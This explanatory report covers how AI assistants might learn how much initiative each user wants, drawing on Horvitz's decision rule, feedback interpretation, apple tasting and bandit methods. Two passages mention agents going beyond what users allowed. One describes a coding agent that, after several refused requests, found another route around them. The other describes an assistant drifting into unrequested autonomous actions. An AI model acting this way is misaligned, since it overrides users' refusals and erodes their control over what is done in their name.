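# How AI assistants learn how much initiative each user wants

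## What an initiative level is and how an assistant could learn one

A proactive assistant is a program that offers help or acts without being asked. A calendar reminder is a simple example. Assistants that run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can do much more because they can read a person's email, write documents and operate other software. People differ in how much of this they want. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* that when an assistant interrupts at bad moments or takes too much on itself, users lose trust in it and begin to ignore its suggestions or switch off its proactive features. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to build assistants that adjust to the individual user.

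Suppose a colleague emails Ruth asking to review the budget with her on Thursday afternoon. An assistant with access to her mail and calendar could respond in at least five ways.

| Response | What the assistant does | What it leaves to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Everything |
| Suggestion | Shows a note that she is free at three on Thursday | Using the note or ignoring it |
| Question | Asks whether she would like to send an invitation | Answering |
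| Draft | Writes the invitation but does not send it | Checking and sending |
| Action | Sends the invitation and tells her afterwards | Noticing a mistake and undoing it |

An initiative level is a position on this scale, which shows how far the assistant goes without a request. An intervention is any unrequested suggestion, question, notification or action, so every row except silence contains one.

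Other researchers divide the scale differently. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) has three depths: preparing material without showing it (which would look like silence to Ruth), suggesting, and executing without further confirmation. *The New Social Image* (2026), a paper on AI in the workplace, uses an older division into reactive, proactive and autonomous systems, where a proactive system takes the initiative but leaves the action to the user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their scale starts from a request the user has already made, so it fits Ruth's email imperfectly, but their main argument still applies. They argue that autonomy is a design choice developers can make separately from capability, and that an agent able to finish a whole job can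 still consult its user before each step. If so, the same assistant can run at a different level for each user.

### Timing, depth and form

Ruth might welcome a draft but resent its timing or the chime that comes with it. When to intervene, how far to go and how to present the result are separate matters. Xuan and colleagues divide these further into five kinds of preference: when interventions are welcome, which areas of life matter most to the user, how much control the user keeps, how the assistant phrases things, and how all this should change from place to place.

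*Jarvis* (2026) provides a little evidence for treating how an assistant interrupts separately from when it interrupts. The study tested a speech agent that listens to group conversations and steps in when it detects a problem. In one part of the experiment the agent spoke up directly, and in another it raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. Participants' average rating for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 with speaking to 4.70 with hand-raising, while their ratings of whether the agent had picked an appropriate moment stayed about the same. The hand-raising part always came later, so some of the gain may have come from people getting used to the agent. Still, an assistant would probably learn the wrong thing if it treated every complaint about a loud interruption as a wish for fewer interruptions.

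### Horvitz's decision rule

The usual starting point for deciding when to intervene is Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can start something.) The paper described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside the Outlook email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that this user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it could not work out the day, it opened the whole week and let the user choose.

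To choose among these options, Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does not act, and the user wants the service or does not. Two differences between those values are enough for the decision. Let B be the gain from wanted help, meaning how much better off the user is than if the program had stayed silent. Let C be the cost of unwanted help, again compared with silence. If p is the probability that the user wants help, intervening pays on average when

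p × B > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. For Ruth, who works in long stretches of concentration, an unwanted intervention might do three times as much harm as a wanted one does good. With B = 1 and C = 3, her threshold is 0.75. Her colleague Omar finds a wrong guess about as bad as a right guess is good, so B = 1, C = 1 and his threshold is 0.5. If the assistant estimates a 0.6 chance that an email calls for a meeting, it should step in for Omar but not for Ruth.

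The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. Doubling both leaves it unchanged, so an assistant doesn't need to know how much Ruth dislikes interruptions in absolute terms. But the ratio changes with circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted intervention is more disruptive when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and less disruptive on a large screen, where a needless window covers nothing important. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Researchers use the term "interruptibility" for how disruptive an interruption would be at a given moment, and there is a separate literature on sensing it.

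The assistant can also ask, which is usually less annoying than an unwanted action and less useful than a wanted one. Suppose that for both Ruth and Omar, a question gains 0.8 when they want help and costs 0.2 when they don't. Asking then beats silence when the probability that they want help is above 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2. Compared with asking, acting gains 0.2 more when they want help, but when they don't, it costs 2.8 more for Ruth and 0.8 more for Omar. Acting therefore beats asking only above a probability of 0.93 for Ruth and 0.8 for Omar. For each of them, the assistant stays silent below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. At a probability of 0.85, it would send Omar's invitation and ask Ruth about hers.

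The middle band, where asking is best, can disappear. If an unwanted question lowered Omar's utility by 0.9 instead of 0.2, asking would not be his best option at any probability, and the assistant should either act or leave him alone. The same method works when suggestions and drafts are added as options, and the five responses to Ruth's email could need up to four thresholds.

Researchers still use the rule. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), on agents in group chats, traces its subject back to Horvitz's trade-off between the value of acting and the cost of interrupting. An bases a survey, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, on the same trade-off and finds that two bodies of research have hardly cited each other. Work on interruptions from 1999 to 2017 treated the cost carefully but had no assistant capable of doing much. Work on proactive agents from 2024 to 2026 has far more capable assistants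 but addresses the cost only in fragments. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) argues that frameworks like Horvitz's under-specify the psychological consequences of unrequested help. C can include consequences such as feeling watched or incompetent, but the formula offers no way to measure them, so nobody knows the value of C for a real user.

### Maes's two thresholds

Some years before Horvitz, Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Laboratory arrived at a similar arrangement by a less formal method. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes one agent that sorted email and another that handled meeting invitations. Each started with very little knowledge and watched its user work, storing every situation together with what the user did. For an email, the stored details included the sender, the recipients and the words in the subject line. When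 a new message came in, the agent looked up the most similar stored cases, perhaps five, and predicted that the user would do the same again.

The agent also computed its confidence in each prediction. Confidence was high when the most similar past cases agreed and cases pointing to other actions were less similar. It was low when the agent had few similar cases, so a new agent seldom made suggestions or acted. The user set two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent offered its prediction as a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record for the user to inspect. Users could therefore require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. Ruth, for example, might let the agent file newsletters at 0.6 but send invitations only at 0.95.

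Maes returned to the approach in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. According to the lecture notes in Brandeis University's *Agents*, the article posed the problems of competence, or how an agent learns when, with what and how to help, and trust, or how a user comes to feel comfortable delegating to it. The 1993 paper had already addressed trust, arguing that people feel they have lost control if an agent is highly autonomous from the first day, while gradual improvement gives them time to learn how it makes its choices. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, a 2026 survey, also reports that users typically prefer little proactivity at first and can come to want more with familiarity. The threshold may therefore shift while an assistant is learning it.

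The evidence that the MIT agents worked was limited. Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, and they had low confidence in nearly all of the wrong ones. But the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected the agents to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent.

### What is left to learn

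LookOut and the MIT agents learned what a user was likely to want or do, but not the threshold for how sure to be before stepping in. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved the message as an example of one that called for scheduling. It could also fit its timing to a user by recording how long that person spent on messages of different lengths before turning to the calendar. But its thresholds were either defaults or values that users entered. Maes and Kozierok also left users to set the thresholds for the MIT agents.

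Learning someone's initiative level means estimating that missing part, which is the thresholds for one person and one kind of action, or the ratio of C to B that determines them. This is harder than predicting behaviour, because an assistant may correctly predict that Ruth will accept a meeting when she still wants to write the reply herself. If she dismisses its draft, the assistant can't tell why from the click alone. She may not have wanted the meeting, in which case its estimate of p was too high, or she may have wanted the meeting but not the draft, in which case its threshold for drafting was too low.

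An assistant can draw on several kinds of evidence. Reactions are the most plentiful, such as when Ruth accepts, dismisses, ignores or edits a suggestion. Researchers call this implicit feedback because the assistant has to infer the preference from her behaviour. Corrections are rarer and clearer, as when she tells the assistant never to send an invitation before she has seen it. A stored preference is a general statement that the assistant keeps and applies later. Xuan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the assistant to ask before any purchase over $50. Finally, users can choose settings directly, such as the thresholds in LookOut.

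### How researchers score an assistant

Suppose an assistant reviews 100 of Ruth's emails. She would have liked help with 20 of them. The assistant intervenes on 30, including 15 of those 20.

Precision is the share of interventions that the user wanted, here 15 out of 30, or 0.5. Recall is the share of wanted interventions that the assistant made, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.6. A false alarm is an unwanted intervention, and Ruth had 15. Research on proactive agents usually gives the false-alarm rate as a share of all interventions, so it is one minus precision, again 0.5. In other fields, it is the share of occasions when the user needed no help but the system intervened anyway, which would be 15 out of 80, or 0.19. The definition of recall varies between papers too. *Proactive Agent* (2024), which trained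 language models to offer help unprompted, also counts an agent's silence toward recall when the user needed nothing.

These scores don't account for how much a user gains from a useful intervention or loses from a useless one. At B = 1 and C = 3, Ruth gains 15 units from the 15 useful interventions and loses 45 from the 15 useless ones, so she would be better off without the assistant. Omar, with the same emails and the same F1 of 0.6, would break even. An assistant is worth having only if its precision is above the user's action threshold, which F1 doesn't take into account. F1 can also overrate an assistant that always intervenes. If users want help half the time, intervening at every opportunity gives an F1 of about 67%. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) reports a similar F1, 66.47%, for a small model trained for proactive help, with recall of 100% and precision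 of 49.78%, based on an automated judge's verdicts.

Recall is also hard to measure in ordinary use. The assistant sees how Ruth responds to the 30 interventions it made, but it usually gets no feedback on the five emails where she wanted help and got none.

All of this affects how fast an assistant can learn. Ruth may get only a few emails a week that imply a meeting, and she will not put up with many bad guesses while the assistant learns that her preferences differ from Omar's. A threshold learned from meeting invitations may or may not transfer to paying an invoice, where a mistake costs far more. The learned level can also drift. If Ruth starts approving invitations without reading them, an assistant that treats each approval as evidence that she wants more initiative could end up sending them on its own, a level of initiative she never chose.

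## What accepting, dismissing, ignoring and editing reveal

An unwanted meeting and an unwanted draft are only two of the reasons why Ruth might turn down a draft invitation.

For Ruth to accept a suggestion, she has to notice it. The content has to be right, the moment has to suit her, and she has to be happy for the assistant to go this far. She may also accept something she doesn't want because refusing takes more effort. A simple formula puts these together:

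P(accept) = s × [w × a + (1 − w) × b], where w = q × m × i.

Here s is the chance that she notices the suggestion and w is the chance that she wants it. The second part splits w into the chances that the content is right (q), that the moment is right (m) and that this much initiative is welcome (i). She accepts a suggestion with probability a if she wants it and b if she doesn't, and b rises with the effort of refusing. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2022) uses a model of clicks on search results that has the same form as the first part. Multiplying q, m and i treats them as independent, which is convenient but won't always hold, since Ruth probably minds a draft less on a slow afternoon.

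The acceptance rate doesn't reveal how much initiative a user wants, because it also depends on other things, such as whether the content and timing are right. Suppose Ruth and Omar notice every draft and accept exactly the ones they want. For Ruth, the content is right 90% of the time, the moment is right 90% of the time, and she welcomes drafting in half of all cases, so she accepts 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 40%. Omar welcomes drafting in 90% of cases, and the moment is right as often as it is for Ruth, but his calendar is out of date and half of the drafts have the wrong time. He also accepts about 40%. A third colleague wants only one draft in ten but accepts a third of the others to get them off the screen, which also makes 40%. The assistant should draft less for Ruth, fix its calendar data for Omar and make refusing easier for the third colleague. Recording more acceptances and refusals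 would make the 40% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which of these changes a user needs.

### Ignored suggestions

Search engine researchers have dealt with a similar problem for years. People click mostly on the results at the top of a page, partly because they never look at the rest. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) uses an examination model. In its simplest version, a user clicks on a result if and only if she has looked at it and finds it relevant. A missing click therefore doesn't show that the result was irrelevant.

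The same reasoning applies to a note in a side panel that Ruth never clicks. Assume the assistant starts with a 0.5 probability that she welcomes such notes. If she does, she clicks on 80% of the notes she sees. If she doesn't, she clicks on 10%. Now she leaves one note alone. If the assistant takes for granted that she saw it, the probability that she welcomes notes falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18.

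If there is only a 0.4 chance that she looked, the probability of no click is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 when she welcomes notes and 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96 when she doesn't. The probability that she welcomes notes then falls only from 0.5 to 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.96) = 0.41, so the assistant has learned little.

When a user ignores several notes in a row, the reason she isn't looking also matters. She might glance at the panel only now and then, or she might have closed it weeks ago.

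| Assumption about looking | After 1 ignored note | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth sees every note | 0.18 | 0.0005 | Almost 0 |
| She sees each note with probability 0.4, independently | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| There is a 0.4 chance that she has the panel open at all | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

In the last row, the estimate drifts back towards its starting point. If she ignores twenty consecutive notes, the panel is probably closed, which isn't evidence about whether she would welcome them.

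A click is easier to interpret. The chance that Ruth looked, s, multiplies the probability of a click in both cases and cancels out, so a single click raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.89 whether s is 0.4 or 1. Joachims and colleagues use a related method, which counts only the clicks and divides each by the chance that the user looked at that position. If Ruth clicks on two notes out of ten and sees 40% of them, this correction suggests that she wanted about five.

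This requires an estimate of s. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues ran an experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. They swapped the top result with one at a random position and compared how often people clicked the top result in each place. They estimated that users looked at the least-examined position about 12% as often as the top one.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Identifiability Matters* when clicks can be used to separate how relevant an item is from how likely the user is to see it. In their graph, each dot is a way of displaying an item, and a line joins two dots if the same item has appeared in both ways. Relevance is recoverable from clicks, up to a common scaling factor, if and only if all the dots are connected, directly or through other dots. For example, an assistant might always put newsletter suggestions in the side panel, where Ruth clicks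 on 20%, and meeting suggestions in pop-ups, where she clicks on 50%. She may care less about newsletters, or she may seldom look at the panel. The two dots aren't connected, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the assistant moves some randomly chosen meeting suggestions to the panel and she clicks on 20% of those, then she sees the panel 0.4 times as often as the pop-ups, and she wants both kinds of help equally.

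The scaling factor doesn't matter for a search engine, which only has to rank results. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a related class of models, where random swaps determine everything except an additive constant. But an assistant has to compare a probability with an action threshold, so it needs the absolute number. If Ruth sees every pop-up, she wants 50% of the meeting suggestions, which is below her threshold of 75%. If she sees only five pop-ups in eight, she wants 80%, and the assistant should go ahead. Swapping can't distinguish these cases. The assistant would need at least one display that it knows she has seen, such as a message that stays up until she responds.

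The calculations above assume that whether a user sees a note is unrelated to whether they want it. *A General Framework for Pairwise Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) points out that the two are often related, because systems put relevant items where people will see them. Ruth might also open the panel mainly when she hopes to find help there. If she sees 60% of the notes she would welcome and 20% of those she wouldn't, one ignored note lowers the estimate to 0.35 instead of 0.41.

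The second difficulty is that the correction needs a lot of data. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a method that ignored whether users had looked barely improved with more clicks, but on small datasets it beat the corrected method, whose estimates were noisier. Their live test had thousands of clicks to learn from. Oosterhuis reports a more efficient correction that needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match the older one's results with a billion. Ruth will never produce that many, so an assistant would have to estimate s from many users together, or record whether the panel was on her screen.

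### Dismissals and acceptances

A dismissal at least shows that Ruth saw the suggestion, so s drops out of the formula. She may have dismissed it because of its content, its timing or the level of initiative. If closing a suggestion is tedious, people also dismiss fewer of them, and the remaining dismissals come from those who mind most.

Acceptances are weaker evidence than they look. By the time Ruth decides whether to use a draft, the assistant has already interrupted her. If the draft saves her two minutes and the interruption took ten, she should still use it, because refusing won't give her the ten minutes back. Her acceptance shows that having the draft was better than not having it from that point on, whereas Horvitz's rule compares the whole intervention with silence. Her acceptance also doesn't show which level of initiative she prefers. She may send the assistant's draft even if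 she would have preferred a question first.

Users may also accept actions they don't want. Oosterhuis discusses "trust bias" in search, where people click on high-ranking results against their own preferences because they trust the ranking. Users could well trust an assistant with a good record in the same way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about AI agents' permission requests and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines, and that an adaptive system shouldn't treat them alone as evidence that the user wants it to decide the same way in future.

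### Edits

An edit contains far more information than a click because it shows what the user wanted instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework for learning from edits, in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. In each round, the user supplies material such as notes for an email, the agent writes a text, and the user edits it. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or parts of words) needed to turn the agent's text into the user's. The agent's goal is to minimize the total edit distance over all rounds.

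The CIPHER method describes a user's preferences in words. For each new task, it finds the most similar earlier tasks (up to five in the experiments), and a language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description, such as "bullet points, brief". The agent writes its text with that description in the prompt. If the user hardly changes anything, CIPHER stores the description with the new task. If she changes more, the language model proposes a preference that would explain her edits, and CIPHER stores that instead. The language model doesn't have to be retrained for each user, and the user can read and correct the inferred preferences.

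Gao and colleagues tested this over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails. GPT-4 played the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. It still needed between four and five times as much editing as an agent that knew the true preferences. Two simpler methods that learned a single preference for all documents did worse on summaries than the agent that learned nothing, which suggests that giving Ruth one initiative level for everything could also work badly. The checks with people were small. In one, three people edited 20 outputs, following preferences the researchers had assigned to them.

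Later work improved the method and exposed weaknesses in the test. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) had the agent rewrite its text repeatedly, revise its description of the user after each attempt, and drop any inferred preference that earlier samples didn't support. They report a 33% improvement over CIPHER, again with a simulated user. They also found that edit distance in PRELUDE correlated only weakly (about −0.4) with how well the agent had understood the user's preferences. A text that the user leaves unedited might match 65% of her preferences or all of them. The agent's draft also influences what she writes, so in their own test the user writes each text independently. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) found in a theoretical analysis that none of the algorithms it considered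 is always the best choice, though a simple combination of them worked best in two domains.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both simulated users and real people. With simulated users, both of their learning methods beat the baseline after a single example. With people, one method showed no significant improvement across ten summaries. The other improved significantly, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because everyone in that group seemed to be only cutting sentences. In the texts for children, people's edited versions averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for the simulated users' versions. The method also can't distinguish people who change nothing because they are satisfied from those who don't want to bother. The study is too small to settle much. Of the 76 people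 who signed up, 30 remained after exclusions, and none of them had left the first summary unedited. The study also left out CIPHER's search for similar tasks. Still, it suggests that the 31% and 73% are poor guides to what real users would experience.

A more basic problem for learning about initiative is that the agent in PRELUDE writes something in every round, because the user has given it a task. The edits can therefore teach it how the user likes things written, but not whether the user wants a draft at all. If Ruth deleted an entire unrequested draft, a system built this way would record a very large edit and might wrongly conclude that she likes extremely short emails.

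*DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that plans outreach and writes the emails, partly separates these cases. It summarises edits to plans and actions separately from edits to emails, so it doesn't treat removing a person from the plan as the same kind of lesson as changing a sign-off. From email edits it learns only format and style, such as replacing "Best regards" with "Thanks", and ignores changes to content, such as a specific date. But someone who shortens a plan may be objecting to the people they removed or to the system doing the planning.

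When Ruth deletes a draft, what she does next is often a better clue than the deletion.

| After deleting the draft, Ruth... | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Sends no invitation | She didn't want the meeting, and the estimate of p was too high |
| Sends an invitation with a different time or different people | The content was wrong |
| Writes nearly the same invitation herself | The content was right, but she didn't want the assistant to write it |

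The third row is the clearest behavioural sign that the assistant should not have started. It is also easy to miss, because a system that compares the two texts would measure a small edit distance and count the draft as a success. These readings are plausible guesses, and Ruth could have deleted the draft by accident. But Salerno and colleagues found people who think this way. One interviewee said he would rather delete a file himself, even when an agent has a good reason to delete it.

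### What "don't do that" covers

When a user explicitly corrects the assistant, it no longer has to do most of the guessing about what caused the user's reaction, but it does have to work out how broadly the correction applies. If Ruth says "don't do that" after the assistant sends an invitation, she could mean this invitation, invitations to this colleague, all invitations, or anything sent under her name. She may also mean only this week.

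One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and tried another route, and he couldn't tell whether that route respected his refusals. They recommend that tools let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. Forbidding an agent to open a password file, for example, is narrower than forbidding anything that requires the password.

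If the assistant reads Ruth's correction too narrowly, it will annoy her again and she will probably correct it again. If it reads the correction too broadly, it stops offering help she would have liked, and it gets no reaction from her that could reveal the mistake. This is a reason to read corrections narrowly when the action is easy to undo. For a payment or a message to a client, repeating the mistake once could do more harm than a long period without help, so the broad reading is safer until the assistant has asked what she meant.

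### Undoing, late reversals and requests

If the assistant acts first and reports afterwards, Ruth's main way of objecting is to undo the action. An undo takes effort, so it is decent evidence that something was wrong, and what she does next helps to explain it, as it does after she deletes a draft. The lack of an undo is much weaker evidence, because she may not have noticed the action, and she can't call back an email that her colleague has already read. An assistant that learned from undo rates could therefore look most successful at the actions that nobody can reverse.

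A later reversal can change what an earlier acceptance means. Ruth approves an invitation on Monday and cancels it on Wednesday. If her colleague wrote in between to say he was ill, Monday's approval still counts. If the invitation had the wrong date from the start, she probably approved it without reading it, and the assistant should treat it as an unread approval. Waiting a few days before learning from approvals would catch some of these cases, but the assistant would learn more slowly.

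If the assistant stays silent about an email and Ruth then asks it to set up the meeting, her request shows that she wanted help. But people who ask for help don't always want it without asking. Coco, the desktop assistant described in *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), treats requests and repeated work as missed opportunities, though the paper notes that these are not confirmed preferences.

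### Isolating the initiative preference

To learn i, an assistant needs evidence in which the initiative level varies while the other causes stay the same, or in which the user gives her reason. Most edits provide neither, nor do acceptances, dismissals and ignored suggestions at a single level. Useful evidence includes text the user writes by hand that nearly matches the assistant's suggestion, and corrections with a clear scope.

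After a dismissal, the assistant could also ask why, offering two buttons, "wrong details" and "I'd rather write these myself". One answer would distinguish Ruth from Omar, which their acceptance rates could never do. However, the question is itself an interruption, and people may tap whichever button is closer.

Alternatively, the assistant can randomise its level of initiative, much as in the search experiments. For similar emails, it sometimes shows a finished draft and sometimes asks "Shall I invite Ana for Thursday at three?", with the same details either way. Suppose Ruth and Omar both welcome a question 90% of the time. Ruth would then agree to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the questions, compared with 40% of the drafts, so she objects to the drafting. Omar would agree to about 40% of both, because wrong times would lead him to reject questions too. The comparison works only if saying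 yes to a question takes about as much effort as accepting a draft. The assistant must also sometimes show Ruth a draft when it already has some evidence that she would prefer a question.

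## The cost of exploring and the limits on learning speed

Showing Ruth that extra draft is a form of exploration, in which an assistant intervenes or holds back partly to learn how the user reacts. If she doesn't want the draft, showing it wastes some of her time. But an assistant that never explores can repeat the same mistake for years, because it gets most of its feedback when it intervenes.

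### Apple tasting

The standard model of one-sided feedback comes from *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000). Apples arrive one at a time, and a learner decides from the look of each whether to taste it or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Another paper called *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filters as a real example, since people seldom check the messages a filter has hidden. For an assistant, tasting means intervening. It can learn that a suggestion was unwanted when the user dismisses it, but it usually gets no feedback when it misses a chance to help.

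Suppose Ruth wants help with only one of many kinds of email, and the assistant doesn't know which. With feedback on every email, it could stay silent until the first email of that kind arrived, learn from that one mistake and make no more. With one-sided feedback, the same strategy would keep it silent forever, so it has to offer help on a random share e of her emails. Over T emails, this produces at most e × T unwanted suggestions. It also produces about 1/e missed opportunities before the assistant happens to offer help on an email of the right kind. The total is smallest when e = 1/√T, which gives 2√T mistakes. Over 400 emails, the assistant should offer help on 5% and could make up to about 40 mistakes, half unwanted suggestions and half missed opportunities.

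Now suppose Ruth wants help with everything except one kind of email. The assistant can start by intervening every time. It makes one mistake, and when Ruth dismisses that suggestion, it learns the exception.

Long and colleagues proved a general version of this. They showed how to convert a learner that gets feedback on every case, and makes at most M₊ unwanted interventions and M₋ misses, into one that handles one-sided feedback and makes, on average, at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes over T cases. Only the term for misses grows with T. Raman and colleagues proved that for some problems no method can avoid this √T growth, even though a learner with full feedback would make only a fixed number of mistakes. They also found growth close to √T when the feedback is noisy, as people's reactions are. The learner still improves, because its mistakes become a smaller share of all cases. In Ruth's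 example, 2√T is 10% of 400 emails but only 2% of 10,000.

Nearly all early methods relied on random trials, which could make an assistant seem erratic. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the first widely applicable method that doesn't need them. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that chooses which case to judge next. An assistant with a backlog of emails could use that freedom to start with the ones where a wrong guess would do little harm.

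### Two ways to get stuck

An assistant that applies Horvitz's rule to its current best estimate, with no exploration, can get stuck in silence in two ways.

The first mistake is to start too cautiously. Ruth's threshold is 0.75, so if the assistant begins with an estimate of 0.6 for some kind of email, it says nothing. She might actually welcome help with 90% of those emails, but the estimate will stay at 0.6 because the assistant gets no evidence that could change it.

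An assistant can also start well and then stop making suggestions because of bad luck. Omar wants 60% of the suggestions the assistant could make, and his threshold is 0.5. The assistant begins with one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary dismissal, so its first estimate is 0.5, and it intervenes as long as the estimate is at least that high. There is a 40% chance that he dismisses the first suggestion, in which case the estimate drops to a third and the assistant never tries again. It also stops if dismissals outnumber acceptances at any later point. The chance that it ever stops is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, even though Omar wants most of its suggestions.

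The opposite mistake, continuing to offer suggestions to a user who doesn't want them, corrects itself. If Omar wanted only 40% of the suggestions, the assistant would certainly stop eventually, after five suggestions on average. This is a reason to start optimistically. If the assistant starts with three extra imaginary acceptances, the chance that it wrongly gives up on Omar when he wants help falls from 67% to 20%, but if he doesn't want help, he gets 20 suggestions on average instead of five. A later section covers how data from other users can help to choose the starting point.

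Shao and colleagues warn of the second trap, in which an agent trained only on accepted and rejected suggestions may learn to intervene less often and so receive less feedback. They therefore built Coco to look for the missed opportunities described earlier as well, which give it some evidence from the times it stayed silent.

### Contextual bandits

A "one-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. In the bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between finding the best machine and using it. A contextual bandit, as *OLIVIA* (2026) defines it, also gets some information before each choice. For Omar's assistant, one round would go as follows:

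1. **Context.** An email arrives, and the assistant notes the sender, the time of day and how busy Omar seems.
2. **Choice.** It stays silent, asks a question or shows a draft.
3. **Reward.** It turns his reaction into a number, such as +1 for a welcome draft and −1 for an unwanted one. Silence counts as 0, because the other values measure the change from silence.
4. **Update.** It revises its estimate for the option it chose in contexts like this one. It doesn't see what the other options would have earned.

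When the assistant can only stay silent or make one kind of intervention, this is the apple-tasting problem again. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) notes that the two problems are mathematically the same once the losses are rescaled.

Researchers measure performance by regret, the reward the best choices would have earned minus the reward the assistant did earn. A draft for Omar is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so an assistant that stays silent has a regret of 20 after 100 opportunities and 40 after 200. If regret keeps growing in proportion to time, the assistant isn't learning. Grant and Leslie describe a classification of such problems as trivial, easy, hard or hopeless. Apple tasting is classed as easy because, with the best methods, regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of emails, so four times as many emails lead to only twice the regret.

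These results assume that the reward measures what matters. An points out that health apps can learn when to intervene by randomising their prompts and measuring a validated outcome, but general assistants have no agreed outcome to learn from. An assistant rewarded for clicks will learn to get clicks, even when they don't reflect what matters.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses random draws to determine when an assistant explores. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains the simplest version, in which the assistant counts successes and failures for each option. The counts define a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. In each round, the assistant draws one rate at random from each option's curve, picks the option with the highest draw, and adds the result to that option's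 counts.

For Omar, the assistant would suggest help whenever the draw is above 0.5. If the curve starts out flat and he dismisses the first suggestion, there is a 25% chance that the assistant will try again at the next opportunity. After five dismissals in a row, that chance is 1.6%. Ruth's threshold is higher, so the assistant backs off sooner. Its chance of making a suggestion to her is 25% at the start and about 6% after one dismissal. For both users, the chance shrinks with each dismissal but never reaches zero.

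Russo and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with two simpler methods, using an example with three options. The agent is almost sure that the first succeeds 60% of the time and the second 40%. It has barely tried the third, which it also expects to succeed 40% of the time. A greedy method, which always picks the highest estimate, would probably stay with the first option forever. A method that explores at random would waste trials on the second option by picking it as often as the third. Thompson sampling picks the first option 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second almost never.

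This could look like moodiness to Omar, who might get a draft on Tuesday and nothing on Wednesday for an almost identical email. Upper-confidence methods instead judge each option by the highest value that is still plausible given the data, so an assistant using one would take a lot of initiative for the first few weeks and then less. Grant and Leslie say that these methods often become competitive only over very long runs, and Thompson sampling did better in their simulations. They also proved that Thompson sampling's regret grows no faster than √(d × T × log T), where d is the number of features that describe the context. Four times as many features would double that limit, so an assistant that considers the sender, the hour, the workload and much else may have to make more mistakes before it learns what to do.

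### Limiting the losses

Neither method limits how much worse off Omar can be while the assistant experiments. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) adds such a limit. Its example is a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The learner has a default option and must always have earned at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default alone would have earned, where α is the fraction it is allowed to lose. Using the default builds up a margin above this minimum. The learner tries something else only if, by a pessimistic estimate, its earnings will still meet the minimum afterward.

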